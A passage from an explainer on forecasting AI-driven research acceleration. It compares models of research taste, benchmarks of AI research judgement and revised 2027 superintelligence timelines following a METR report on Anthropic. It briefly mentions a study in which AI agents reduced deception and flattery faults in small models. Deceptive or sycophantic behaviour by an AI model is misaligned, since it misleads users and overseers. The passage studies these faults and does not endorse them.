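The forecasters agree closely about the human gap, but some of their figures imply a slowdown and others a speedup. At Lifland's August rate of 2.3 SDs a year, a multiplier of about 4.6 would be enough for a speedup. No survey of researchers' opinions could reliably distinguish a multiplier of 4 from one of 4.6.

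The August version of the model also made very fast takeoffs less likely for a different reason. It includes the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from a better training method. The calculation in the table leaves out this delay.

### An alternative that doesn't use the human gap

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden base their estimate mainly on how quickly software has become more efficient as researchers put in more effort. Their central quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if r is greater than one.

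They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after AI automates AI research. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. In the AI Futures Project's December model, the equivalent of r is m/β, which is 0.79. The two groups' central estimates are therefore on opposite sides of 1, the threshold for acceleration, but each group's range includes the other's estimate.

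Davidson and Houlden treat an improvement in AI as an increase in the number of researchers working in parallel. AI Futures Project considers this a less natural unit than taste. The objection is partly right, because extra researchers are a poor substitute for a better one when progress depends on the best idea. But past gains in efficiency can be measured, while a company can't look up how good its researchers' taste was ten years ago.

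METR's simpler model treats taste and coding as a single skill, so METR uses it to forecast when AI will automate research, but not how fast progress will be afterwards. METR adds that progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

### How reliable are the inputs?

The taste multiplier comes mainly from surveys asking how much better the best researchers are than the median. Lifland thinks people at AI companies have some intuition about this. But they may overrate famous colleagues, because those colleagues' results also reflect the computers and assistants they gained through earlier successes.

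In the model of Sinatra and colleagues, a physicist three SDs above the median gets four times as many citations as the median physicist from a project of equal potential. This independent estimate matches Lifland's multiplier, which makes a gap of that size more believable, although the model covers citations rather than the value of experiments, and established physicists rather than AI company researchers.

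Only one survey, with 12 respondents, directly tests the assumption that every SD is worth the same factor. The answers imply that an SD between the 90th percentile and the top is worth about the same as an average SD between the median and the top. The ratio of the two was 1.01 if the researchers came from a group of 1,000, and 0.95 if they came from a group of 100. This supports the formula within the human range, but 12 opinions are very little evidence.

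The size of the group also affects how much each SD is worth. If the "top researcher" people have in mind is the best of 100 rather than the best of 1,000, that person is about 2.3 SDs above the median instead of 3.1. With a multiplier of 3.7, each SD is then worth a factor of 1.75 rather than 1.55. In the December calculation, that change alone would be about enough to make the doublings speed up.

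One reviewer of the model criticised it for averaging everyone's taste. In this calculation, the top researcher in a company of 1,000 supplies only about 0.3% of the total, even if she sets everyone else's direction. One of the modellers replied that they had meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time. The model also leaves out any benefit from people and AI having different strengths.

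Giving leaders more weight would reduce the gain from a SAR. Suppose half of a company's effective taste comes from a leader at 3.7 and half from its average researcher at 1.1. The company's taste then starts at 2.4, so raising everyone to 3.7 makes it about 1.5 times as productive, compared with 3.4 times in the simple model. A company that already follows its best researcher's judgement has less to gain from an AI that merely matches her, though it would still gain a great deal from one with much better judgement.

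The least certain part is how much an AI's judgement could improve. At nine SDs above the median, the formula gives 3.7^(9/3), or about 50 times the median researcher's taste. The reviewer said he had no idea whether someone at that level could find ideas 50 times as good. Small errors in the multiplier also grow, because the calculation cubes it. A multiplier of 3 gives 27 times the median, while 5 gives 125 times.

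The full model sets an upper limit on taste, so its figures rise more slowly than the formula's as AI moves beyond the best humans. But nobody has measured that limit.

The modellers assumed that AI's research taste would improve about as quickly as AI had moved through the human range on a variety of other tasks. But AI has taken anywhere from a few years to several decades to cross that range, depending on the task. Most tasks with known crossing times also give quick, clear feedback, whereas a researcher may wait months to learn whether a choice was good.

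### Measuring AI's taste directly

In the interview, Lifland said that hardly anyone had publicly studied how quickly AI taste improves. Researchers have since tried several approaches, with conflicting results.

On *TASTE*, the test of judging safety research proposals, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Nobody has carried out all the proposals, so there is no record of which were better. Anthropic says the researchers therefore looked for cases where people agreed and used that agreement as the standard.

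The test contains 92 pairs of proposals, so random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The best model's result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. More capable models are evidently not getting better at this test.

A reader of the post by Baig and colleagues objected that neither the people nor the model had made a serious effort. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while the model wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. An experienced researcher can form a useful first impression in ten minutes, but choosing a company's research direction usually takes much longer.

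P-Zero Research, a new organisation, has tested research taste on tasks whose results it can verify. Halstead reports a preliminary finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. P-Zero had not published the evaluation as of August, so outsiders couldn't check who the experts were or how closely the tasks resembled real research. The evaluation still influenced Halstead's estimates and Lifland's decision to raise his two inputs.

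Another result from August 2026 looks even more favourable to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable faults in small AI models, such as deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

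A fourth approach uses citations. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations and tests whether models can predict which approaches will succeed before anyone tries them. It was later retitled *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, which is its conclusion. But papers by well-known researchers can gather citations faster than equally good papers by others, so a model could do badly at predicting citations and still be good at choosing experiments. One reader suggested a more direct test, asking models how to solve a problem that researchers solved after the models' training ended and comparing their proposals with what worked.

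These findings can all be correct because the studies measured different things. The agents at Anthropic worked on faults they could measure, so they could try an idea, check the score and try again. An AI with mediocre taste might win that way by testing many more ideas than a person could. *TASTE* allows no experiments and rewards agreement with experts, so a model would lose points for picking a good proposal that the experts had overlooked.

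The AI Futures Model requires an estimate of how much value an AI gets from each experiment when computing power is limited, which falls between what these tests measure. P-Zero's tasks may come closest. *TASTE* is closer to testing the choice of a broad research direction, where good results are hardest to recognise. A single number for taste would hide the difference if an AI matched the best researchers at selecting the next experiment but was worse than the median researcher at deciding which problem deserves a year of work.

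A fairer comparison would give people and AI systems the same problem and the same limited budget for experiments, then measure how much each improved the result. If the budget were small enough, an AI couldn't make up for poor choices by trying everything.

### The forecast for 2027

The group's dates have moved much earlier in a year. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August the median was November 2027.

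The biggest change followed a METR report on Anthropic in November 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a better one.) The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

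From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of an effect this large by November below 4%. All of them now expect a SAR in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

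They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

A rough calculation explains the summer dates. In the median simulation that matches the speed-up, AI has the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The top researcher is three SDs higher. Ordinary progress adds 2.3 SDs a year, so at 1.7 times that pace AI gains 3.9 SDs a year and matches the top researcher in about nine months, in June 2027.

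That calculation doesn't use the taste multiplier. The AI must cross three SDs whether the top researcher is twice or ten times as good as the median one. A larger multiplier would bring the date forward only indirectly, by making AI more useful to research along the way. The multiplier mainly affects how fast progress becomes once AI approaches the top researcher's level.

The starting point is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. If AI taste was one SD below the median researcher's in September, as the *TASTE* results might suggest, the same calculation gives a date about three months later. If AI is good at choosing experiments but isn't improving at choosing directions, the method doesn't give a date.

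The underlying evidence is also hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important data from the public report, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

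In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorses METR's findings but thinks people have drawn overly strong conclusions from them. He argues that extra computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. If so, the 1.7-fold figure overstates AI's contribution, and the model's feedback cycle is weaker than it looks.

His other objection is about the step from a SAR to TED-AI, which the AI Futures Model treats largely as a matter of further AI research. People who expect slower progress often think AI will first need data from other fields, which may take a long time to collect. METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research, so its report provides no evidence about this step. The gap between median and top AI researchers doesn't help with this step either, because choosing better AI experiments doesn't by itself supply the data an AI would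 need to match the best surgeon or trial lawyer.
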